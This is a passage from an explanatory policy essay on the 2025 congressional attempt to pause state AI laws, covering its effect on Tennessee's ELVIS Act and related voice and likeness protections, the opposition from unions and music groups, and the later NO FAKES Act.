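# How performers' unions and music groups opposed the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

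## The moratorium and the state laws on voice and likeness

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Technology and business groups backed this moratorium. Governors of both parties, state attorneys general, children's advocates, songwriters' groups, music trade bodies, and the unions of actors, musicians and writers opposed it. The creative groups had their own reason to oppose it, because a few states, starting with Tennessee, had recently given people new rights against computer-made copies of their voices and faces, and Congress had not. The Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after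 complaints from states*.

### What the states had given performers

The new laws grew out of the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control mainly commercial uses of their name, image, likeness and often voice. Calvert (2024) notes in *Generative AI, Soundalikes and Publicity Rights* that the scope of this right varies widely from state to state. Only about half the states have statutes that extend it past death.

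California's statute protects a singer's actual voice but not an imitation of it. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler's version of "Do You Want to Dance" for a car commercial. Midler turned the agency down, so it hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) that California's judge-made common law gave her a claim even though the statute did not. The court confined the claim to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A session singer whom few listeners could name would struggle to meet that test, as would a star whose cloned voice appeared in a free song rather than an advertisement.

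Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, the ELVIS Act, drops most of those conditions. Both chambers of the state legislature passed it unanimously, according to Rothman's *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2024), and Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024. The state had a large music industry to protect. *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024) credits music with more than 61,000 jobs and $5.8 billion of the state's output.

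The Act amends a 1984 statute that already covered names, photographs and likenesses in advertising. The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), gives every individual a property right in the use of their voice. It defines "voice" as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. Anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice to advertise or raise funds without consent is liable, as was already the case for a photograph. Anyone who publishes, performs or transmits a voice or likeness is also liable if they know that the individual did not authorise the use. Liability also extends to anyone who supplies "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, if they know that the individual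 has not agreed. The Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although the governor's office announced it as protection against the misuse of AI.

The reach of the toolmaker provision is uncertain. In *The ELVIS Act* (2024), a client note published within weeks of the signing, the law firm Latham & Watkins called the provision a novel form of secondary liability and could not say what "primary purpose or function" would mean in court. An app that only sings in one named star's voice seems clearly covered. A general voice generator that will imitate almost anyone on request is a harder case, since arguably no particular person's voice is its main product. The firm also noted that, unlike the 1984 law, neither the publishing provision nor the toolmaker provision expressly requires commercial use. A non-commercial deepfake could therefore bring liability, as could a human impressionist's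 performance if the law is read broadly.

The Act also lets a record company sue in its own name to enforce an artist's rights if it holds the artist's exclusive recording contract or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. This helps to explain why labels and their trade bodies, as well as performers' unions, had a stake in the Act's survival.

Most of the remedies carry over from the 1984 statute. A claimant can ask a court to stop the use, to impound or destroy the infringing material, and to award actual damages plus any profits from the infringement. According to the law firm WSGR, a violation can also be a criminal misdemeanour. The right lasts for ten years after a person's death and then for as long as the estate keeps exploiting it, ending after two years of proven non-use. The Act exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but unlike the 1984 statute,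 it does so only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use.

Other states followed. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a briefing by Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, describes two of their laws. A 2024 Illinois law lets people sue over unauthorised digital replicas, which are recognisable computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. A Utah law on personal identity took effect on 7 May 2025, days before the moratorium appeared.

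Creators also relied on two California laws from 2024 that work differently. AB 2602 governs contracts for digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA, the union of some 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers, had made it a legislative priority along with AB 1836, a companion bill on dead performers. The union welcomed both for "making explicit consent in California mandatory". AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level details of their training data by 1 January 2026, including the data's sources and its copyright and licensing status (Haykel, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, 2025). Such a summary need not list particular songs, but a songwriter could still learn from it whether a company had trained its music generator on copyrighted recordings and whether it had paid for them.

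No federal law gave performers an equivalent right over replicas. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in the same week as the House vote, requires platforms to remove sexually explicit images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not cover cloned singing voices. The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas, but in January 2026 Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the House bill as having advanced no further than its introduction on 9 April 2025. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a hearing on deepfakes in May 2025 that Tennessee needed its protections and that until Congress passed a law that displaced them, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things".

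### Why a ban became a condition on broadband money

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law with an ordinary statute, but an ordinary bill generally needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. They could avoid that requirement through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that limits debate in advance, so that a simple majority is enough. The moratorium was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which was going through Congress under reconciliation.

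The Byrd rule, which the Senate first adopted in 1986 at the urging of Robert Byrd of West Virginia, bars matter "extraneous" to the budget from reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes the rule's six tests, two of which bore on the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending or revenue nor the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. A senator has to object to a particular passage, and if the presiding officer agrees, that passage is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the objection takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, hears arguments from both parties and gives advice before the bill reaches the floor.

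A 2015 dispute shows how much a provision's form can matter. The House had voted to repeal the requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the repeal was extraneous, despite its large savings, because the policy change far outweighed the effect on the budget. Senators then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. Some argued that this had the same effect as repeal, but the parliamentarian accepted it because a tax penalty is a budgetary device.

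The House's moratorium had the weakness of the outright repeal. It told states what they could not enforce, and it needed no federal dollar to do so. The Institute for Law & AI wrote of its "clear incompatibility" with the reconciliation rules. Eligibility criteria for federal money, by contrast, usually count as terms and conditions of spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, accordingly turned the prohibition into an eligibility criterion and attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays for internet connections through grants to the states. The provision moved as follows in 2025:

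- **11–14 May.** Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on 11 May. The committee advanced it early on 14 May after an amendment to remove it failed, as Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, reported.
- **22 May.** The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Shortly before, its drafters had added an exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties.
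- **5 June.** The Senate Commerce Committee published its version, which Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the next day. It replaced the direct ban with the BEAD condition and added $500 million to the programme for AI infrastructure.
- **21–22 June.** The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that this version satisfied the Byrd rule. Her ruling spared it the 60-vote threshold, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025) noted.
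- **25 June.** Cruz issued a revised text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* presented it as an "optional $500 million state AI program".
- **26 June.** Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had reopened the question and wanted a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*.
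- **27 June.** MacDonough cleared the provision again, on condition that it touched only the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) carried the Senate Democrats' announcement.

In that last week, the two sides disagreed about how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new fund. Cantwell disputed this in a second briefing, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that the 25 June text reached all $42.45 billion. The federal government had already committed the older money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. The new text blocked such commitments "under this section", which Cantwell read as covering the entire BEAD statute. It also let the Commerce Department cancel a state's existing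 grant and reissue it with the AI condition attached. On this reading, Utah, which had $317 million and a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of AI, could have lost access to its money without applying for a share of the new fund.

MacDonough ruled on 27 June that the moratorium could be a condition only of the new $500 million fund, not of the whole broadband programme. Under the broader condition, Tennessee could have lost its broadband grant by keeping the ELVIS Act in force, if the moratorium covered the Act at all. The narrower condition would have let the state decline its share of the new fund and keep enforcing any of its AI laws.

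### The case for the moratorium

Supporters mainly objected to having many states regulate AI separately. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 9 June that it would be "a very dangerous thing" for all 50 states to regulate AI in a patchwork, as quoted in Law360's *Commerce Official Turned US Rep. Slams 'Absurd' AI Proposal*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was very hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". An AI model goes on sale everywhere at once, so its developer may have to meet the strictest state's rule, or several rules that conflict.

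Business groups added that small firms would suffer most. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, called compliance with many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry" in a statement that Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee reprinted in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Manufacturers, retailers and the US Chamber of Commerce made similar arguments, and several groups argued that the country would lose ground to China if states slowed American companies down. Sean Heather of the Chamber told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

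Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the same subcommittee that state legislators grow attached to the frameworks they have written and then resist a national law that would replace them. He blamed that resistance for the failure of federal privacy legislation the year before. By this reasoning, Congress had to pause state laws before it could pass a federal one, and the task would get harder the longer it waited.

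This argument has some merit. Even Haykel, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised both drafts, granted that preemption could spare small companies real costs and need not be harmful. But the statements the committee collected did not include an estimate of those costs. The provision also set no national standard to replace the state rules, and it did not require Congress to write one during the ten years. Performers could also point out that the right of publicity had differed from state to state for decades before voice cloning existed, and that advertisers and studios had adapted.

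Cruz's committee maintained that performers would lose no rights under the moratorium, because the Senate text "explicitly preserves" the states' traditional authority over publicity and likeness.

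## Whether the moratorium would have disabled the ELVIS Act

Cruz went further than his committee in an interview on 26 June 2025, saying the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she would probably stay with Cruz if the provision left laws like Tennessee's alone.

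Critics argued that every draft put the Act at risk. The drafts exempted "generally applicable" laws without defining the term, and the ELVIS Act is a borderline case because it never mentions AI but was passed in response to it. Its general right over voices had a fair chance of surviving, but its liability for toolmakers was at greater risk.

### What each draft exempted

The House-passed text would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (text in Transparency Coalition, *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025). It defined AI systems to include any tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI, which would have covered a voice-cloning app.

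The text then spared any law that imposed no substantive requirement on AI, whether for design, data handling, documentation, civil liability or anything else. A law that did impose such a requirement could survive if it was a "generally applicable law" and applied the requirement "in the same manner" to non-AI models and systems with "comparable functions". In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, Zweifel-Keegan took this to mean that technology-neutral laws were safe. An example would be a fraud statute that covers deceptive messages regardless of how the sender produced them.

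Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union thought the drafting might defeat this purpose. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, a collection of comments by Hendrix (2025), Venzke pointed to the word "and" between the conditions for exemption. Read literally, it exempted a law only if the law treated all technology alike and was mainly meant to clear obstacles to AI or streamline permits for it. Few consumer protection or civil rights laws would meet both conditions.

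The House also exempted any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. This could have helped Tennessee, where violating the ELVIS Act can also be a misdemeanour. But the exemption may have protected only criminal prosecutions. Haykel read it that way when assessing a Virginia law on synthetic content, concluding that the criminal part would survive but the right to sue for damages might not.

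The Senate Commerce Committee's text of 5 June, reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), had no exemption for criminal penalties and left out the comparison with non-AI systems. A requirement on AI could stand if it arose under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". This exception would have covered the right that Bette Midler relied on in California.

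On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that lasted about a day. Their amendment shortened the moratorium to five years and gave examples of generally applicable laws, including those on "rights of publicity" and "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". It also added a condition that such laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

### Does the ELVIS Act single out AI?

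The Act's wording was the best evidence for Cruz's position. It protects a voice whether the sound is real or simulated, however the simulation was made. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, noted that the voice provision is not limited to AI and could cover any unauthorised use of a person's voice. According to Axios (2025), Cruz maintained that laws not specific to technology, such as intellectual property laws, would be unaffected. In Hendrix's collection, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a supporter of the moratorium, proposed testing whether a law singles out AI for regulation. He conceded that there might be edge cases.

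The toolmaker provision is harder to defend on this ground. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as "squarely targeted" at those responsible for AI models and platforms that generate audio. The House's comparison with non-AI systems weakened Tennessee's case further. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports observed that realistic deepfakes exist only because of AI, which leaves a court with little to compare them to. A human impressionist can do a similar job but is not a "model" or a "system".

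Haykel rated the whole Act as possibly barred under both the House text and the Senate text of 5 June. He thought much depended on whether a court examined only the 2024 amendments, which it might see as a law about AI, or the entire statute, which it would see as a 1984 right of publicity with a gap filled in. Tennessee could then argue that the right had always been general. Haykel expected litigation but did not predict the result.

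Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, described a similar problem in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They wrote that if a state amended its general privacy law to put special duties on companies using AI, the general law would stand but the amendment might not. The comparison is imperfect because Tennessee's amendments also apply to people who do not use AI.

Frazier and Thierer also described an argument Tennessee could have used, based on the presumption against preemption. Under this presumption, which courts sometimes apply, a federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. If the moratorium was ambiguous, they wrote, judges might therefore limit it to laws directly about AI. They acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies when Congress expressly displaces state law, as the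 House text did.

Months after the Senate vote, specialists still agreed little on what "generally applicable" means. Bullock (2025) used the ELVIS Act to illustrate this in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a December commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI had found no past cases that did much to clarify the phrase in this setting, and Bullock thought different courts would probably reach different conclusions.

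### The comma in the compromise

The Blackburn-Cruz amendment was supposed to remove this doubt by naming voice and likeness laws. Within hours of its release, Arnold and Bullock (2025), writing for LawAI, argued in *The AI Moratorium* that it had probably failed to do so. Their argument concerned a long sentence structured roughly as "a generally applicable law, such as a law on child safety or rights of publicity, or a body of common law, that may address AI without undue or disproportionate burden".

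The final condition could apply only to common law, the nearest item, in which case publicity laws would be exempt without further conditions. Or it could apply to everything in the list, and the ELVIS Act would have to pass the burden test. Arnold and Bullock favoured the second reading because a comma separated the condition from the list, which lawyers often take as a sign that a condition covers all the items before it. They also saw little reason to impose the test on common law alone, since common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

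Applying the test, they wrote that laws like the ELVIS Act almost exclusively target AI systems and their outputs, and that AI companies would bear nearly all of the effect. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, agreed that such laws necessarily burden AI disproportionately. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), including the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, also agreed in a letter to the Senate on 30 June.

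Published copies of the amendment differ in punctuation. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quotes the phrase about burden with commas around it. Cantwell's office omitted the commas when it quoted the amendment in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. LawAI's second argument holds with either punctuation.

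Supporters rejected this analysis. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Adam Thierer said that the amendment merely clarified an existing exemption. He expected states to abuse the exemption by passing AI regulations under other names. Chilson told Reason that the new wording made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. Thierer did not offer another reading of the sentence, but a different reading is reasonable because a court might hesitate to conclude that Congress had named publicity laws as exempt and then removed the exemption in the same sentence.

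LawAI still has the stronger case on the wording. The condition was "undue *or* disproportionate", so a company could win by showing only that the burden fell mostly on AI, even if Tennessee had good reasons for imposing it. That would be easiest to show for the toolmaker provision.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, objected on different grounds. In *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*, Calemine warned senators that the compromise was in one respect "dangerously worse" than the text it replaced, because companies could now use the burden test against long-standing common law. The June text had exempted common law outright, but the compromise subjected it to the test on either reading of the comma. A claim like Midler's would probably pass, since it applies equally to human imitators, but defendants would have had a new ground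 for contesting it.

### Four creators' laws under three drafts

California's AB 2602 might have fallen outside the moratorium because it makes certain contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable, which regulates agreements between performers and producers and puts no duty on software. But Haykel thought that an Illinois law restricting employers' use of AI would probably be blocked, and MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* included bans on unauthorised digital replicas among the laws likely to be affected. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the easiest to classify because it applies directly to AI developers.

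In the table below, verdicts with an asterisk are inferences from the wording alone. The others rest on the views of the people named.

| Law | House, 22 May | Senate, 5 June | Blackburn-Cruz, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act: right over one's voice | Disputed: Haykel thought a bar possible, but the right also covers human imitation | Disputed: Cruz's later assurance conflicts with Haykel's rating | Disputed: Arnold and Bullock thought it probably barred; Chilson thought the new wording helped |
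| ELVIS Act: liability for tool suppliers | Probably barred*: it regulates software with few non-AI equivalents | Disputed*: it names no technology but mainly affects AI suppliers | Probably barred*: AI suppliers would bear most of the burden |
| AB 2602: contracts for digital replicas | Disputed*: it regulates contracts, but also limits how producers use AI | Disputed*: for the same reason | Disputed*: the amendment names likeness laws but adds the burden test |
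| AB 2013: disclosure of training data | Probably barred: Haykel noted that it imposes duties on AI developers | Probably barred: Haykel gave the same reason | Probably barred: Cantwell's office said it regulates AI directly |

### What a state would have lost

Haykel's scale measured how likely each law was to be "voided", but no draft would have repealed any of them. The House text would have stopped enforcement for ten years and left the laws on the books. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) considered it unresolved whether states could, after the ten years ended, pursue violations committed during them. If not, states could not have pursued a company in 2036 for releasing a cloned voice in 2027.

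Under the Senate version, Tennessee could in principle have kept enforcing the Act by declining its share of the new $500 million fund. An even split among the 50 states would have given each $10 million. Tennessee's existing BEAD allocation, which the Commerce Department announced in 2023, was about $813 million, so the state had far more to lose if that money was also at stake.

In *The AI Moratorium*, written for LawAI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained how the moratorium could have disabled the ELVIS Act. The Commerce Department could have cancelled grants beyond the new money, so a state that accepted even a small part of the $500 million could have lost its whole allocation if it later enforced a covered law, even by mistake. Tennessee could easily have made that mistake because the ELVIS Act is so hard to classify.

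After the parliamentarian objected, Cruz's side changed the text again on 27 June. The Center for American Progress (2025), which had criticised the earlier text in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, found that the changes dealt with nearly every problem it had raised about the older grants. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, maintained that their concerns still applied to the text as it stood on the afternoon of 30 June. Cantwell's office argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money and the moratorium attached to it. Tennessee would have had to weigh that risk before deciding whether to enforce the Act.

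### Whether performers could still have sued

The ELVIS Act depends mainly on lawsuits by performers and record companies. All three drafts of the moratorium restricted what a state or its local governments could "enforce", so on a literal reading a singer, as a private party, could still have sued a voice-cloning company. Frazier and Thierer wrote that courts could still hear claims under existing laws, though their example was consumer protection law. DLA Piper treated the effect on private litigation as uncertain.

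There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. As Haykel pointed out, the drafts listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI, and much civil liability arises in private suits. A state court that orders a company to pay damages is also enforcing state law. The Supreme Court has treated private suits this way under the Airline Deregulation Act, which forbids states to "enact or enforce" laws relating to airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court held that the act blocked passengers' claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute, although they could still sue for breach of contract. By analogy, a performer might have lost the right to sue under the ELVIS Act but could still have enforced a contract that limited the use of a replica.

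LawAI cited the same airline law to argue that companies could invoke the moratorium in court without waiting for the Commerce Department to act. Arnold and Bullock wrote that a company expecting a state to sue could ask a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable, or could wait and use the moratorium as a defence. They were writing about suits by states, but the defence would work equally well against a singer if judges treated private claims as state enforcement. Cantwell's office assumed that judges would, and warned that parents and consumers suing technology companies would have to deal with the burden test. Under the Senate text, this problem would have arisen only in states bound by the funding condition.

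### What older law would have left performers

Even if the ELVIS Act had become unenforceable, performers would have kept some protection. Like Midler, who won against Ford's advertising agency, the singer Tom Waits successfully sued over an imitation of his voice. His case was against Frito-Lay and its agency over a radio advertisement for Doritos, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an award of more than $2 million for the misappropriation. Farella Braun + Martel's *Is Tennessee's Prohibition of AI Sound-Alikes Revolutionary?* sees no reason why either singer would have done worse if the advertiser had used AI instead of a human imitator. Both relied on California common law. The Senate's June text expressly exempted common law, and the House text probably spared it as generally applicable, unless Venzke was right about the "and".

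Waits also won a false endorsement claim under federal trademark law, which a moratorium on state laws could not have affected. Tennessee's 1984 protections for names, photographs and likenesses in advertising would probably have survived too, since they predate generative AI. But both singers' cases were against advertisers that used a fake voice, whereas the ELVIS Act also covers suppliers of some of the tools that make one.

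## What the unions and music groups wrote and what they wanted

On 23 May 2025, the day after the House passed the moratorium, 33 unions, trade bodies and artists' groups wrote to Senate party leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer and asked them to reconsider it. They wrote as members of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 creative organisations in 34 countries. Over the next five weeks, other creative groups sent their own letters or asked people to call their senators. The music bodies mostly argued that AI companies were taking voices and songs that belonged to other people, while the unions mostly argued that AI was harming workers, in the arts and elsewhere. Both complained that Congress was removing state protections without providing federal ones. In making this complaint, they did not say how much preemption they would accept if Congress did provide protections.

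### Letters and appeals before the Senate vote

Five entertainment unions signed the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025): SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians, Actors' Equity, the American Guild of Musical Artists, and IATSE, which represents stage and film crews. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, also signed, along with several songwriters' groups and A2IM, a trade body for independent record labels. Three prominent music bodies did not sign: the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the National Music Publishers' Association and the Nashville Songwriters Association International. Their absence is weak evidence of where they stood, because a trade body can lobby without signing an open letter.

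The signatories warned in a single sentence that state laws against deepfakes were at risk. They wrote more about laws that require AI companies to disclose their training material. Without such laws, they argued, artists would find it "difficult or impossible" to prove that a company had taken their work. They also wrote that the bill would wipe dozens of state laws "off the books", although it would not have repealed any.

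The following week, the Society of Composers & Lyricists issued a call to action. The Dramatists Guild, an association of playwrights and theatre songwriters, relayed it. The society warned that the moratorium would override "essential protections like Tennessee's ELVIS Act", but the telephone script that came with the appeal did not mention music or voices. Callers were asked to introduce themselves as voters who never miss an election and to say that the moratorium would expose millions of Americans to harm from a fast-developing technology. The guild advised callers that they did not need to be eloquent, because political offices mostly count how many people are for and against. *Remove State AI Regulation Ban in Reconciliation Bill*, an undated appeal from musicians on Action Network, also asked people to contact their senators.

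On 18 June, unions from many industries sent senators a joint letter. IATSE announced that it had joined the AFL-CIO and 18 other labour organisations, but the AFL-CIO (2025) letter has 33 signatories, including the federation itself. Five are entertainment unions: Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians, IATSE, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East. Of these five, only the writers' guild had not signed the Campaign's letter.

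Creative workers were one of seven examples in the AFL-CIO letter. The others included nurses scheduled by secret algorithms and warehouse workers monitored by their employers even in bathrooms. The signatories wrote that generative AI was stealing the work of writers, performers, journalists and film crews, "including their likeness".

Schleuss (2025), the president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, wrote to senators on 26 June and said little about copying. He said the union did not oppose AI and had negotiated more than three dozen collective agreements covering its use at work. He argued that states should likewise be free to try different rules. The moratorium did not directly threaten those agreements, because it restricted only state and local governments.

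Blackburn and Cruz had published their compromise by 30 June. That day McAnally (2025), the executive director of Songwriters of North America, rejected it and every other version of the moratorium. She wrote that state legislation had been "the only immediate and accessible avenue" for many songwriters to fight the unauthorised use of their work and identities. The Writers Guild of America East urged people to call their senators at once. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats reprinted its appeal in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

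Of these groups, only the composers' society named the ELVIS Act. The Act does not appear in the two joint letters or in the letters from McAnally and Schleuss. A likely reason is that a senator from another state had little cause to worry about a Tennessee law. Many of the people these groups represented would also have gained nothing from it.

### The property case and the labour case

Copyright is federal, so a moratorium on state laws would not have changed whether a company may train its model on a song without a licence. But before suing, a songwriter needs some reason to believe that the company copied the song, and AI companies rarely list their training data publicly. The training data summaries that California's AB 2013 requires were meant to provide part of that evidence.

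A songwriter who has already sued can also demand training records through the court, so "difficult or impossible" was too strong. A summary could still help a songwriter decide whether a lawsuit was worth the cost.

Both this argument and the one about deepfakes are about protecting what creators own. A right over their voice lets singers refuse a clone or charge for it, and disclosure helps copyright holders find out who owes them money. These protections most help people with a recognisable voice or a valuable catalogue. They do little for a session guitarist who loses work to generated music that imitates nobody, or for most of IATSE's 170,000 technicians and craft workers. McAnally complained that AI was also "mimicking songwriting styles", but neither copyright nor the ELVIS Act protects a style.

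The labour case covers these people better. They need rules on how employers may use AI, and in 2025 many of those rules did not exist. The AFL-CIO's signatories therefore defended both existing state laws and the states' freedom to pass new ones. They noted that all 50 states had considered AI legislation or regulation and that about 40 had passed some. IATSE mentioned digital impersonation as only one of several dangers, alongside surveillance, discriminatory hiring, job losses and unsafe automation.

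The unions described the moratorium's exemptions less accurately. Those who signed the AFL-CIO's letter wrote that the exemptions were too narrow to save "any actual guardrails", but the Senate text then under discussion exempted common-law claims like Bette Midler's.

The Campaign's signatories objected to one provision, so a Republican senator could satisfy them and still vote for the president's bill. The AFL-CIO's signatories called the moratorium one of many reasons to oppose the bill. Schleuss asked senators to support any amendment that removed the moratorium and to reject a final bill that kept it. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians, Actors' Equity and IATSE signed both joint letters.

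### The demand for a federal baseline

The Campaign's signatories accepted that in many areas people need the same rights wherever they live, and that a uniform standard gives companies more predictability. But they objected that Congress "typically enacts a baseline of federal protection" before it displaces state rules, and this time it had not. McAnally similarly insisted that states keep the right to act "until robust, enforceable federal protections are enacted".

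Both statements imply that some preemption would be acceptable once a federal law was in place, without specifying how much. A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can replace state law altogether. The NO FAKES Act, which many of the same groups support, combines the two approaches.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do to state law

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current Senate version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, with Blackburn among its 15 co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a property right over highly realistic, computer-generated replicas of their voice or appearance.

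Parts of the bill closely follow the ELVIS Act. A record company could sue over replicas of an artist under exclusive contract, and anyone who supplied a tool primarily designed to copy specific people without permission could be liable. As introduced, the bill limited replica licences granted by living adults to ten years and required them to describe the intended uses. It waived those limits where a collective bargaining agreement covered digital replicas, so unions such as SAG-AFTRA could negotiate their own terms.

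SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter backing the NO FAKES Act (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The Recording Academy also supports the bill (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Senator Blackburn's office (2026) listed Songwriters of North America and the American Federation of Musicians among the bill's supporters. All four groups had signed the Campaign's letter against the moratorium.

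The preemption clause displaces state-law claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work". The bill does not define that phrase, which presumably covers songs and films but not ordinary advertisements. The clause then spares three kinds of claim:

- claims over digital replicas that already existed under state statutes or common law on 2 January 2025;
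- claims that existed on that date against suppliers of products capable of making replicas;
- claims under state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever the date of the statute.

Tennessee enacted the ELVIS Act in 2024, well before the cutoff, so both its right over voices and its liability for toolmakers should survive. In *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, a note for the law firm Holland & Knight, Donaldson (2026) concluded that the bill would not preempt the Act. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the Act would "likely" be safe. California's common-law protection against sound-alikes also predates the cutoff.

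The NO FAKES Act would take some power from states that acted later. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists the preemption of future state replica laws among the bill's main features. Utah's law on personal identity took effect in May 2025, so the bill would probably override any new claim that law created over replicas in songs or films. The bill would also prevent Tennessee from adding a stronger claim of that kind to its ELVIS Act.

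The federal bill's effect on New York is less clear. After the cutoff, the state enacted a disclosure law on "synthetic performers", computer-generated figures that resemble no identifiable performer. Byte Back wrote that it remained to be seen how the law and the bill would interact. The bill's preemption clause applies only to claims that protect a real individual's voice or likeness, which suggests that New York's law would stand.

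The bill would preempt much less state law than the moratorium would have. It deals with one subject, replaces the state claims it preempts with a federal right, and leaves states free to regulate training data, hiring algorithms and workplace surveillance. But its preemption clause has no end date, while the moratorium would have expired after ten years, or five in the compromise version.

Support for the bill is consistent with McAnally's condition that states keep their powers until federal protection arrives. It is harder to reconcile with the AFL-CIO letter, whose signatories included SAG-AFTRA and the musicians' federation. The letter defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a ban on future lawmaking. Both unions now seem willing, at least on digital replicas, to give up most future state laws in return for a national right.

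### Free-speech objections and the blocked vote

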